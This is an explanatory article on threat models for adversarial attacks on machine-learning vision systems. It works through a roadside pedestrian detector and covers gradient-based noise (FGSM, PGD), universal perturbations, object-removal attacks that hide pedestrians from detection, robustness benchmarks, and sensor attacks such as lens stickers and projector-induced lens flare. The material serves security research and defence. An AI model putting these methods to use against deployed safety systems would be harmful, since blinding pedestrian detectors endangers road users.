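# The threat model of an attacker who injects noise into a machine-learning system's input

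## The path from scene to prediction, and what a threat model states

An input-level attack on a machine-learning system deliberately changes the data that a deployed model receives but leaves the model itself untouched. If an attacker alters video before it reaches a detector, the detector can miss a pedestrian or report one who is not there, even if it performs well on clean video. The difference between the altered input and the clean one is the perturbation, often loosely called noise. It may be a faint pattern spread over a whole image, a band of interference, or a piece of empty road pasted over a person.

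How serious such an attack is depends on who could carry it out and from where. A threat model states assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey, considers the whole route the data takes, whereas earlier threat models for machine learning mostly considered the algorithm in isolation. Sensors or data stores supply the input, software processes it, the model computes an output, and an outside system or person acts on that output. An attacker can interfere at each step. The current official vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

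### From light to a warning

In one example system, a fixed camera on a pole above a pedestrian crossing sends video over a network to a computer that runs a pedestrian detector. When the detector finds somebody on the crossing, a roadside transmitter warns approaching drivers. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2019) built a very similar system in *Vision-based Pedestrian Alert Safety System (PASS) for Signalized Intersections*. They used traffic cameras because few pedestrians carry a device that could alert cars to their presence.

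The path begins with light falling on the camera's sensor. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware that shares its short title with the 2016 paper, describes the parts of a modern sensor. A transducer turns the physical stimulus into a weak analogue signal. Conditioning circuits then amplify that signal, filter it and convert it to numbers, and an interface passes the numbers on. In a camera, the result is a grid of brightness readings called RAW data.

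An image signal processor (ISP) turns RAW data into a usable picture through a sequence of modules, which in hardware are proprietary and opaque to the user, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains. Typical steps remove noise, sharpen edges and adjust tones. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) showed that an ISP can destroy, introduce or amplify a pattern that misleads the model behind it, whereas most early work on attacks had treated this stage as neutral. The paper's perturbations, designed to fool one camera's ISP and spare other cameras running the same classifier, reached a 92% fooling rate on the targeted ISP. So whether a given perturbation works can depend on hardware that the model's developers never examined.

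Next an encoder compresses the video to save bandwidth. *Real-time Pedestrian Detection Approach with an Efficient Data Communication Bandwidth Strategy* (2018) identifies the connection between traffic cameras and computers as a bottleneck, and proposes lossy compression, which permanently discards detail, at a level that still lets the detector work. The network carries the compressed stream in packets. Software at the other end decodes it and resizes each frame to the dimensions the model expects, which can be a large reduction. Turkcan (2026) used a camera that records 3840 by 2160 pixels and a detector that takes 1280 by 1280 for a prototype that warns pedestrians and cyclists of each other, described in *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed*.

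The model receives an array of numbers and returns a list of boxes. In an example from Islam and colleagues, the output for a frame of 640 by 480 pixels is one object of the class "pedestrian", a confidence score of 0.77, and four fractions that fix the position and size of the box. Their software then deletes duplicate boxes, ignores people outside the roadway, estimates each pedestrian's location, speed and heading, and issues a safety message every 100 milliseconds.

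A detector discards any box whose confidence score is below a set threshold. An attacker can therefore make a pedestrian vanish by pushing the score below the threshold, without having to make the model report a lamp post instead. Turkcan set a very low threshold of 0.1 to keep small and half-hidden people, and left later stages to remove the false detections.

### Five entry points

The path from the scene to the model has five entry points, places where the attacker can alter the signal or the data.

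| Entry point | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Objects, printed patterns and lighting in the camera's view | Individual pixels, and whatever the lens, ISP and encoder do to the pattern afterwards |
| The sensor | What the camera reports, by way of its lens or its circuits | The scene itself, other sensors, frames already recorded |
| The link or driver | Whole frames, between the sensor and the encoder | The compression and resizing still to come |
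| The network | The timing and completeness of the stream and, if nothing authenticates it, its content | The scene, and the view of any camera on another connection |
| The array handed to the model | Every number the model receives | The model's weights, and the rule that turns boxes into warnings |

Further down the table, the attacker has more precise control but needs deeper access to the system. Papernot and colleagues made a related distinction between attackers who can set the model's input directly and attackers who can act "through pipeline only". The second kind must find a perturbation that survives all the remaining processing. A pattern printed and placed at the kerb has to survive optics, ISP, compression and resizing, while a perturbation written directly to the array bypasses them all.

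Two papers show how much threat models can differ even when the attack enters at the same point, the camera lens. *REVIVE* (2026), a proposal for restoring damaged camera images in autonomous vehicles, assumes an attacker who can cover or dirty one lens but cannot modify the software, alter stored frames or compromise other sensors. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the attacker is alone with the camera for about as long as a routine parking or service stop and leaves a scratch designed to distort estimates of distance. The attacker cannot adjust anything afterwards, so the same scratch has to work on frame after frame. Xiao and colleagues report that most studies of sensor attacks rule out touching the device at all, so the attacker has to work from a distance and judge success by indirect signs such as indicator lights.

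An attacker who can write to the detector's memory, as in the last row of the table, could probably also change its output or switch it off. Researchers assume the attacker can change only the array in order to isolate a weakness of the model, so the assumption is a poor description of any particular intruder. It is still useful because a model that withstands any small change an attacker makes to the array should also withstand the same changes when they arrive by a harder route.

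### Goal, knowledge, access, limits

The attacker's goal has to be more specific than "make the system fail". Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, distinguish attacks that produce false negatives from attacks that produce false positives. At the crossing, a false negative is a missed pedestrian and a false positive is a warning about an empty road. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which steer the output towards a chosen answer, from untargeted ones, which aim for any wrong answer. The threat model in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is untargeted. Its attacker alters either the camera data or the radar data to make perception worse overall, whichever objects are affected.

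Threat models classify attackers by how much they know about the system. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used "white-box" more broadly, for any attacker with some information about the model or its training data. An attacker who knows only the architecture is therefore white-box in their paper but gray-box in NIST's taxonomy. This difference in definitions alone can make comparisons between older and newer results misleading.

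NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. That reasoning fits a model rented from a cloud provider better than it fits the crossing, where nobody can upload pictures to the roadside detector and read its scores. The closest an attacker can get to a query is to walk onto the crossing and see whether a warning goes out.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists an attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge. Its eleven kinds of access include control over what a sensor captures, the ability to query a model for its scores or for its decisions alone, and access to the entire pipeline. The distinction matters when an operator deploys a public model, a case the paper mentions. If the city installs a detector whose weights anyone can download,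 an attacker can know the model completely without ever having touched the city's equipment.

Limits are what the attacker cannot or will not do. A limit may be a cap on the size of the change (the perturbation budget, ε), a restriction to part of the image, a deadline, or a need to go unnoticed.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four parts of a threat model for a system almost identical to the running example, a camera-equipped intersection on a connected-vehicle testbed in South Carolina. The attacker's goal is to make pedestrians disappear from the detector's output. The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's model, nor of where people are standing, because he runs a separate detector to find them. He does need unauthorised access to the roadside computer, or to the video stream before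 it reaches the detector. He is limited to changing the regions around pedestrians, and the result must be visually consistent with its surroundings. The method covers each person with background from an earlier frame, which is easy to obtain because the camera is fixed. In the paper's example scenario, a pedestrian steps out, the roadside computer detects nobody, and the transmitter sends vehicles a message that the intersection is clear.

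The attack removed up to 97.59% of pedestrian detections. In the same configuration, it suppressed every pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames. Against a second type of detector, it removed about 87% of detections and suppressed every pedestrian in 71% to 75% of frames.

These numbers measure what an attacker can do once inside, under favourable conditions. The researchers worked on 191 frames from recorded daytime video, did not break into a live system, and excluded frames with no available clean background from the success rate. The same detector also seems to have both located the pedestrians and scored the result, which would mean the attacker's detector matched the victim's. The experiments measured detections, and the false "clear" message is a small inference from them.

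### Wrong answers and late ones

Security engineers separate integrity from availability. NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform and produce predictions that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown denies other users or processes "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. At the crossing the first is a wrong answer, and the second is no answer, or one that comes too late to use. (NIST's remaining category, privacy compromise, concerns leaks about the model or its training data, and an attacker can cause one without altering anybody's video.)

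Papernot and colleagues observed that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system around it. For example, a prediction can arrive late because of delays outside the model. Turkcan's software needs 30.1 milliseconds to process a frame, but the camera adds 50 to 100 milliseconds in normal conditions and perhaps 200 at worst, even when it is wired directly to the computer. A networked camera also adds encoding, transport and decoding delays, which Turkcan describes as hard to characterise. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025), on a deployment in the Portuguese city of Aveiro, uses a European standards body's maximum delay of 300 milliseconds for warnings to road users. The worst-case camera delay and Turkcan's processing time would leave about 70 milliseconds of that for everything else.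 An attacker who could hold packets back for longer than that would make the warning late without changing any pixels or the model's accuracy on a test set.

An attacker who wants a wrong answer also faces deadlines. Hasan and colleagues' attack took 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, depending on the detector and the resolution, and they cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for safety-critical messages. A slower attack risks being noticed as a system fault.

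In practice the two categories overlap. Xiao and colleagues class blinding a sensor with intense noise as denial of service, and hence as an attack on availability. But a detector that receives a useless image still returns an output, most likely an empty list of boxes. Under Turkcan's decision rule, the system goes idle and makes no sound when it is tracking no pedestrian. A blinded camera could therefore lead to the same silence as an empty crossing, turning a loss of availability at the sensor into a wrong answer at the kerb. Turkcan's register of remaining risks lists sensor tampering or failure as a hazard that neither the test scenarios nor the sensor model covers, and that needs further evidence before the system runs unsupervised.

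NIST's taxonomy covers a narrower range of threats than an operator would. It includes energy-latency attacks, a type of availability attack that needs only query access to the model. It excludes failures that no adversary caused, and it leaves conventional attacks on the underlying computers and platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. The attack by Hasan and colleagues falls only partly within this scope. The attacker gets into the video stream through a conventional intrusion, then alters the frames, which NIST calls evasion because it changes inputs at deployment so that the model's predictions change. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) likewise lists evasion separately from man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two communicating parties. A single attacker can need both, using a man-in-the-middle attack to reach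 the model and evasion to change its predictions.

Unlike evasion, poisoning happens at the training stage. The attacker inserts or modifies training data or tampers with the model's parameters, and the damage stays in the model. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so it behaves correctly again once the input is clean. This distinction holds as long as the detector stays fixed, but it weakens when the operator retrains on fresh footage, which Bitton and colleagues describe as normal for production systems, because frames altered by an attacker may end up in the next training set.

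Researchers hold four views of the attacker on this path. In the first three, the attacker picks the worst possible small noise, disturbs the sensor from outside, or sits in the data path and rewrites what passes. The fourth assumes no attacker and treats noise as a data-quality fault caused by weather, worn equipment or network impairments such as lost packets. Researchers disagree about how chosen noise differs from accidental faults, how hard it is to gain access, when an altered input changes the whole system's behaviour, and which defences protect which entry point.

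## The attacker as a chooser of small worst-case noise

Much of the research on attacks and defences assumes an attacker who can add any perturbation to the model's input, provided it stays within a budget. Researchers who take this view count the model as beaten on an input if any allowed perturbation would make its output wrong. They do not ask who the attacker is or how the noise got into the data.

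### The budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem down in the form that most later work uses. Let x be the clean input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

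The developer has the opposite problem, which is to choose θ so that this maximum, averaged over the data, is as small as possible.

The bars around δ stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can change every pixel slightly under an L∞ budget, while an L2 budget allows either a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

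The most common budget for small images is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 before passing the image to the model. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the attacker can shift all of them at once. Another common budget for the same images is an L2 norm of 0.5, which is enough to move one value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two levels each.

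### Three pixels

Suppose a detector takes three pixels, a, b and c, computes the score 2a − b + 0.5c, and reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) the score is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the detector reports a pedestrian.

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 should lower a, raise b and lower c, because a and c raise the score and b lowers it. The input becomes (0.4, 0.9, 0.0), the score becomes 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.10, and the system no longer detects the pedestrian. The three changes lower the score by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their total, 0.35, is the budget of 0.1 multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and no other allowed change lowers the score further.

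With a budget of 8/255 the same attack would take only 0.11 off the score and would fail. But real images have far more than three pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the attacker can shift its score by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. Imagine a 300-pixel detector that repeats the three weights a hundred times, and a picture that still scores 0.25. The attacker now needs to move each pixel by only about a fifth of one brightness level. (Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.)

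Goodfellow and colleagues tested worst-case noise on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the model.

### Finding the worst noise

A neural network has no single list of weights that shows which way to push each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead, a list with one number per input value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Software computes it with backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use to train the network. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

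x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

1. Run the model on the clean image x and compute the loss against the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one entry for every value in the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: plus where brightening the pixel raises the loss, minus where darkening it does.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.

This gives the worst possible perturbation on a linear model, as in the three-pixel example, and an approximation on a deep network that is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a photograph. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

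Researchers took results like this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation by dividing the straight line from a clean image to its altered version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. If the explanation were right, the whole line should fall within one stretch, but it crossed many. The network was also less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. So a gradient computed at the clean image can become inaccurate well before the end of a full-sized step.

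Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several shorter steps and computing a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Take a gradient-sign step of size α, which is smaller than ε.
3. Apply the projection Π: if any pixel is now more than ε from its clean value, move it back to the edge of the budget.
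4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until the loss stops rising.
5. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Against an attacker with a budget of eight brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single gradient-sign step and to 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

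PGD could still miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and restarted PGD 100,000 times around each. The runs ended on different peaks of nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, but acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak might exist that such attacks would miss.

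### One pattern for many images

Both methods produce noise for one particular image. Against live video, the attacker would have to read each frame, compute several gradients and write the altered frame back before the next one arrived. A universal perturbation avoids this work because it is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many inputs.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small noise pattern can change a model's labels for many natural photographs, and gave a way to compute one. The pattern starts at zero, and the algorithm works through a sample of images one by one. If adding the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push that image across the model's decision boundary, adds this to the pattern, and shrinks the result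 to fit the noise budget. It repeats this over the sample until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports computing one noise pattern for each of six well-known classifiers, using 10,000 sample images and changing each pixel value by at most ten brightness levels. The patterns changed the label on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 images that were not used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled one classifier on more than 30% of new images.

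Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why one pattern can fool a model on many images, even though each image has its own worst direction. The smallest change that fools the model on a given image points toward the nearest part of the decision boundary. When they collected these directions for many images, most lay close to a small set of shared directions. Without this overlap, a universal pattern would do little better than random noise. A pattern drawn at random from the 100 main shared directions fooled the model on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for unrestricted random noise of the same size. Choosing the pattern deliberately raised the share to about 85%.

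Patterns computed for one model can also fool others. The pattern for a network called VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53% of images, so an attacker might not need the victim's exact model. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) built its patterns without sample images, using the features the target network had learned.

This suits an attack on live data because the attacker can do all the heavy computation beforehand. At the camera, the attacker only has to add the same numbers to every frame, whereas the object-removal attack by Hasan and colleagues has to process each frame separately. However, the fooling rates do not transfer directly to the pedestrian crossing, because they come from classifiers that assign one label to a still photograph, and any change of label counted as a success. To hide a pedestrian, the pattern would have to keep the score of every box around that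 person below the detector's threshold as the person walked.

### The case for assuming the worst

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the fullest argument for this view. A central point is that if no perturbation within the budget fools the model, no attacker limited to that budget can succeed, however much they know or however long they search. An attacker who cannot see the model's internals has fewer ways to find a harmful perturbation than one who can, so a model that is safe from the better-informed attacker is also safe from the other, but the reverse does not hold.

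The same reasoning applies to accidents. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, and an engineer would probably conclude that the system never fails. A deliberate search for the worst input is much more likely to expose the fault. This is a reason to run worst-case tests even on systems that nobody would want to attack.

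A stated budget also makes results reproducible, because two laboratories can test the same model under the same limit and compare results. In 2024 a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence mostly hid useful gradients from the standard attacks. With attacks adapted to it, accuracy fell to 11%. An earlier version of that evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence's limit. The new version corrected the bug and the conclusions drawn from it. With a vaguer limit, such as "changes a person would not notice", it would have been hard to show that the perturbations were too large.

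Under this approach, a model's measured weakness does not depend on the attacker's motive. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, a scenario researchers often invoke. They reject defences that work only while the attacker is unaware of them, following a long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

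The coverage argument is logically sound, but it depends on a maximum that researchers can rarely compute exactly. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor, as the 2024 case shows. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that bound. Mathematical proofs can remove this uncertainty, but Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs usually apply to specific test images and to models designed with the proof in mind.

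### What the budget leaves out

The larger difficulty is that the budget doesn't correspond to any limit on a real attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues first justified it by the precision of the equipment, since no sensible classifier should respond to a change too small for the camera to record. Eight brightness levels are well above that threshold. Mądry and colleagues appealed instead to perceptual similarity, meaning that the altered image should look the same to a person. That is a fair standard for judging a model, since a model that fails on such an image has made a mistake no person would make. But nobody at the crossing inspects the video frame by frame, and an attacker who can shift every pixel by eight levels can usually shift it by eighty.

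Many plausible attacks fall outside the budget, so a model can score well at 8/255 and have no protection against them. Hasan and colleagues pasted stretches of empty road over pedestrians, which changes some pixels by far more than eight levels and leaves most of the frame unchanged. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) optimised other distortions, including artificial snow, and found that light snow with carefully placed flakes exposed more errors than heavy random snowfall. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which shifts of hue and saturation, with brightness held constant, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

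In another respect the budget is too large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) showed people the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled its best model. Some no longer looked like the object named on the label, although every change was within the limit. From this small study, the paper estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%. So on images this small, some of the "errors" that attacks produce are reasonable answers, because the attack changed what the picture shows.

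Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model "highly limited" but still defend it. They argue that passing the test does not make a model safe in realistic conditions, but failing it almost certainly means that the model would fail there too. How far this holds depends on the attacker's entry point. The argument is convincing for an attacker who can write to the video frames, because that person can do everything the test allows and more. It is weaker for someone who can only put a printed pattern at the kerb. A low score proves that harmful arrays of pixel values exist, but this attacker cannot set individual pixels. They may still succeed with a large, conspicuous pattern, but that would exploit a different weakness from the one the test measured.

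Carlini and colleagues call direct access to pixels "a common, often implicit, assumption". In the experiments above, the attacker can already edit the pixel array, so the success rates don't show how hard it is to gain that access, or whether an intruder who had it would bother to use gradients.

### Robust accuracy in 2025–2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the most damaging noise the attacker's budget allows. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and compare results on the public leaderboard RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary models not trained to resist attack. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in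 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark and budget | Accuracy under attack | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On ImageNet, the best model on the leaderboard gets about 21 of every 100 images wrong without an attack, and an attacker with half the usual CIFAR budget can make it fail on another 17. All four leading models use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The method raised the L∞ records by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so its records had not changed by July 2026.

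The leaderboard omits the highest ImageNet result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a much larger model on web-scale data and beat the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points. The paper's UCSC-VLAA code repository lists 71.0% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on clean images.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly since 2017, from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% to 75.28%, with the newer figure measured against a tougher set of attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robust accuracy to model size and the amount and quality of training data, and the curves flatten at about 90%. If their estimate of human accuracy is right, a perfect score at this noise budget is neither possible nor desirable, and the best models are about 15 points below the realistic ceiling.

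Even at that ceiling, a model might not classify images as a person would. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to set it against another. The design largely guarantees an average of one half, because a person can agree with only one of two models that disagree. The better evidence is that 17 other robust models, which had no role in making the images, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy measures how stable a model is under small changes to its test photographs, and an attacker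 who isn't limited to small changes can look for images that the model and a person would classify differently.

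## The attacker outside the device, acting on the sensor

Researchers who study sensor security usually assume that the attacker has no digital access and so cannot read or alter a frame. The attacker can influence the model only by using light, sound or radio waves to make a sensor report something false, a technique known as signal injection. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) is typical in assuming a remote attacker who cannot access the camera's hardware, its firmware or the images it captures, but who can buy and study the same type of camera.

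Before working out what would fool the model, this attacker has to know which false readings an outside signal can physically produce in the particular sensor.

### How a false signal gets in

A microphone's transducer is a thin membrane that moves with the sound and produces a weak voltage. An amplifier and a filter prepare the voltage for a converter, which measures it at regular intervals and outputs the numbers. Until it reaches the converter, the signal is a continuous voltage that carries no record of its source. If an attacker induces a second voltage in the wire behind the membrane, the two voltages add.

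Xiao and colleagues divide unintended signals into two classes. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor measures, but too strong or at the wrong frequency. A cross-field signal is a different kind, such as light striking a microphone.

The simplest out-of-range effect is saturation. Above a certain input the output stops rising, so a strong enough light turns part of a camera's picture white whatever is in front of it. Nonlinearity is less obvious. An amplifier's output is never exactly proportional to its input x, and engineers describe the deviation with extra terms:

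output = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

Squaring a mixture of two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Two ultrasonic tones 1,000 Hz apart can therefore leave an audible 1,000 Hz tone in a recording, although nobody in the room heard anything. Researchers have used this effect to send inaudible spoken commands to voice-controlled devices.

Aliasing happens in the converter. A converter that takes fₛ samples per second can only represent frequencies up to half of fₛ. A tone at a higher frequency f shows up in the data at a lower one:

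f_alias = |f − k·fₛ|, where k is f/fₛ rounded to the nearest whole number

Suppose a tone of 1,010 Hz reaches a converter that takes 1,000 samples per second. Then f/fₛ is 1.01, k is 1, and the tone appears at |1,010 − 1,000| = 10 Hz. Between samples, the tone completes one full cycle and a hundredth of another. The full cycle doesn't affect the sampled values, so they advance by only a hundredth of a cycle each time and complete one apparent cycle every tenth of a second. A real 10 Hz tone would have produced the same numbers, so no software can tell the two apart from the samples alone. Designers put a filter in front of the converter to prevent this, but real filters weaken high frequencies without fully removing them, so a strong signal can still get through.

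Cross-field attacks depend on an unplanned conversion of energy. When a laser hits a microphone, the light produces heat, the heat moves the membrane, and the movement produces a voltage. If the attacker varies the beam's brightness in the pattern of a spoken sentence, the microphone records that sentence even in a silent room. Researchers have done this from tens of metres away. Radio waves get in through wiring because any conductor acts as an antenna, most efficiently when its length is close to a quarter of the wavelength. Sound can also disturb sensors that aren't meant to detect it, such as gyroscopes. At the right pitch, it makes a gyroscope's moving parts resonate, and aliasing can then make the rapid vibration look like a slow rotation.

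Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers mostly test sensors for accuracy, using signals within the intended range. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover one cross-field route, but only over limited frequency ranges. Many unintended signals are harmless, though. For instance, ordinary radio interference rarely disturbs microscopic motion sensors, probably because their internal parts are far too small to pick up such long waves.

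The two classes do not cover every attack on a sensor. Xiao and colleagues leave out physical adversarial examples, such as printed patterns that a camera records correctly. They also leave out laser attacks on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, because the false pulses are the kind of signal it is meant to receive. Of the four attacks described next, only electromagnetic interference with a camera clearly belongs to either class. In all four, however, the attacker controls a few physical quantities and cannot directly set the data the sensor produces from them.

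### Dots on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) fooled an image classifier with a mostly transparent sticker on the camera lens. A printed dot on the lens is too close to be in focus, so the camera records it as a faint, blurred patch. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the patch fainter without making it smaller. The attacker therefore cannot draw the fine patterns that gradient methods produce.

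Li and colleagues described each patch as a blend of the scene and the dot:

new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · dot colour

The opacity α is highest at the centre of the patch and decreases towards its edge. To find realistic values, the researchers photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the photograph with the dot. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the size, opacity and fade, leaving only the position of each dot and a choice among ten colours.

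Each dot has two coordinates and a colour, so a six-dot sticker has 18 free parameters. An attacker who could write directly to the same 224-by-224-pixel image would control 150,528 values. Li and colleagues' search took one dot at a time, tried every colour at each of 2,025 positions, kept the best combination, and fine-tuned the positions using gradients. The search required full knowledge of the classifier.

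The paper's headline success rate of 49.6% comes from a simulation. The researchers digitally added ten realistic dots to test photographs of computer keyboards and measured how often the classifier labelled them "mouse", the attack's target label. With one dot, the rate was 27.9%.

The physical test of the attack used printed six-dot stickers and 1,000 video frames for each of five combinations of object and target label. The classifier gave the target label in between 427 and 605 frames per combination, or 52.5% on average, and the correct label in only 27%. The rate for the target label is the more convincing result, because an unusual viewing angle can make a classifier fail without any attack but would be unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen label half the time. Still, each video shows a single object, so its 1,000 frames are far from 1,000 independent trials.

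Li and colleagues also let the search choose any size, opacity and colour. In simulation, this unrestricted attack made the classifier label 83% of street signs "projector". The six printable dots, aimed at a different label, "guitar pick", reached 34%. The different targets make the comparison inexact, but the physical limits clearly made the attack much less successful. The unrestricted pattern was conspicuous and needed colours that a transparent sticker could not reproduce.

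### Patterns in lens flare

The sticker attack requires the attacker to touch the camera once. GhostImage works from a distance, using lens flare and automatic exposure, which are ordinary features of cameras.

When bright light enters a lens, some of it bounces between the glass elements and lands elsewhere on the image sensor, forming patches called ghosts. Man and colleagues found that if the light comes from a projector, a ghost can contain a coarse copy of the projected picture. The ghost and the projector appear in different parts of the image, so an attacker can place the ghost over a stop sign while the projector stands to one side.

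Automatic exposure then makes the real sign fainter. The camera responds to the extra light by darkening the whole frame. In the model that Man and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the brightness of the real scene is multiplied by

γ = E / (E + P)

where E is the ambient light and P is the light that reaches the camera from the projector. If the two are equal, the sign appears half as bright as before. In strong sunlight E is much larger than P, so γ stays close to 1 and the sign barely fades.

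The attacker can brighten parts of the ghost but cannot subtract light. The pattern also gets coarser with distance. In the main experiments, its resolution fell from 32 by 32 cells at one metre to 2 by 2 at five metres. With three colour channels, the attacker can choose twelve numbers in a 2-by-2 pattern.

Man and colleagues first projected shrunken pictures of other traffic signs over a real one. At one metre, the classifier misclassified the real sign as the attacker's target in 33% of trials. When they added the same pictures to the images digitally, the rate was 95%, so the optics had made most of the attacks fail. They then measured how the projector and camera together changed colours and brightness, and searched for patterns that would still fool the classifier after those changes. This version, which assumes the attacker knows the classifier's internals, succeeded in up to 100%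 of trials at short distances and about 40% at longer ones.

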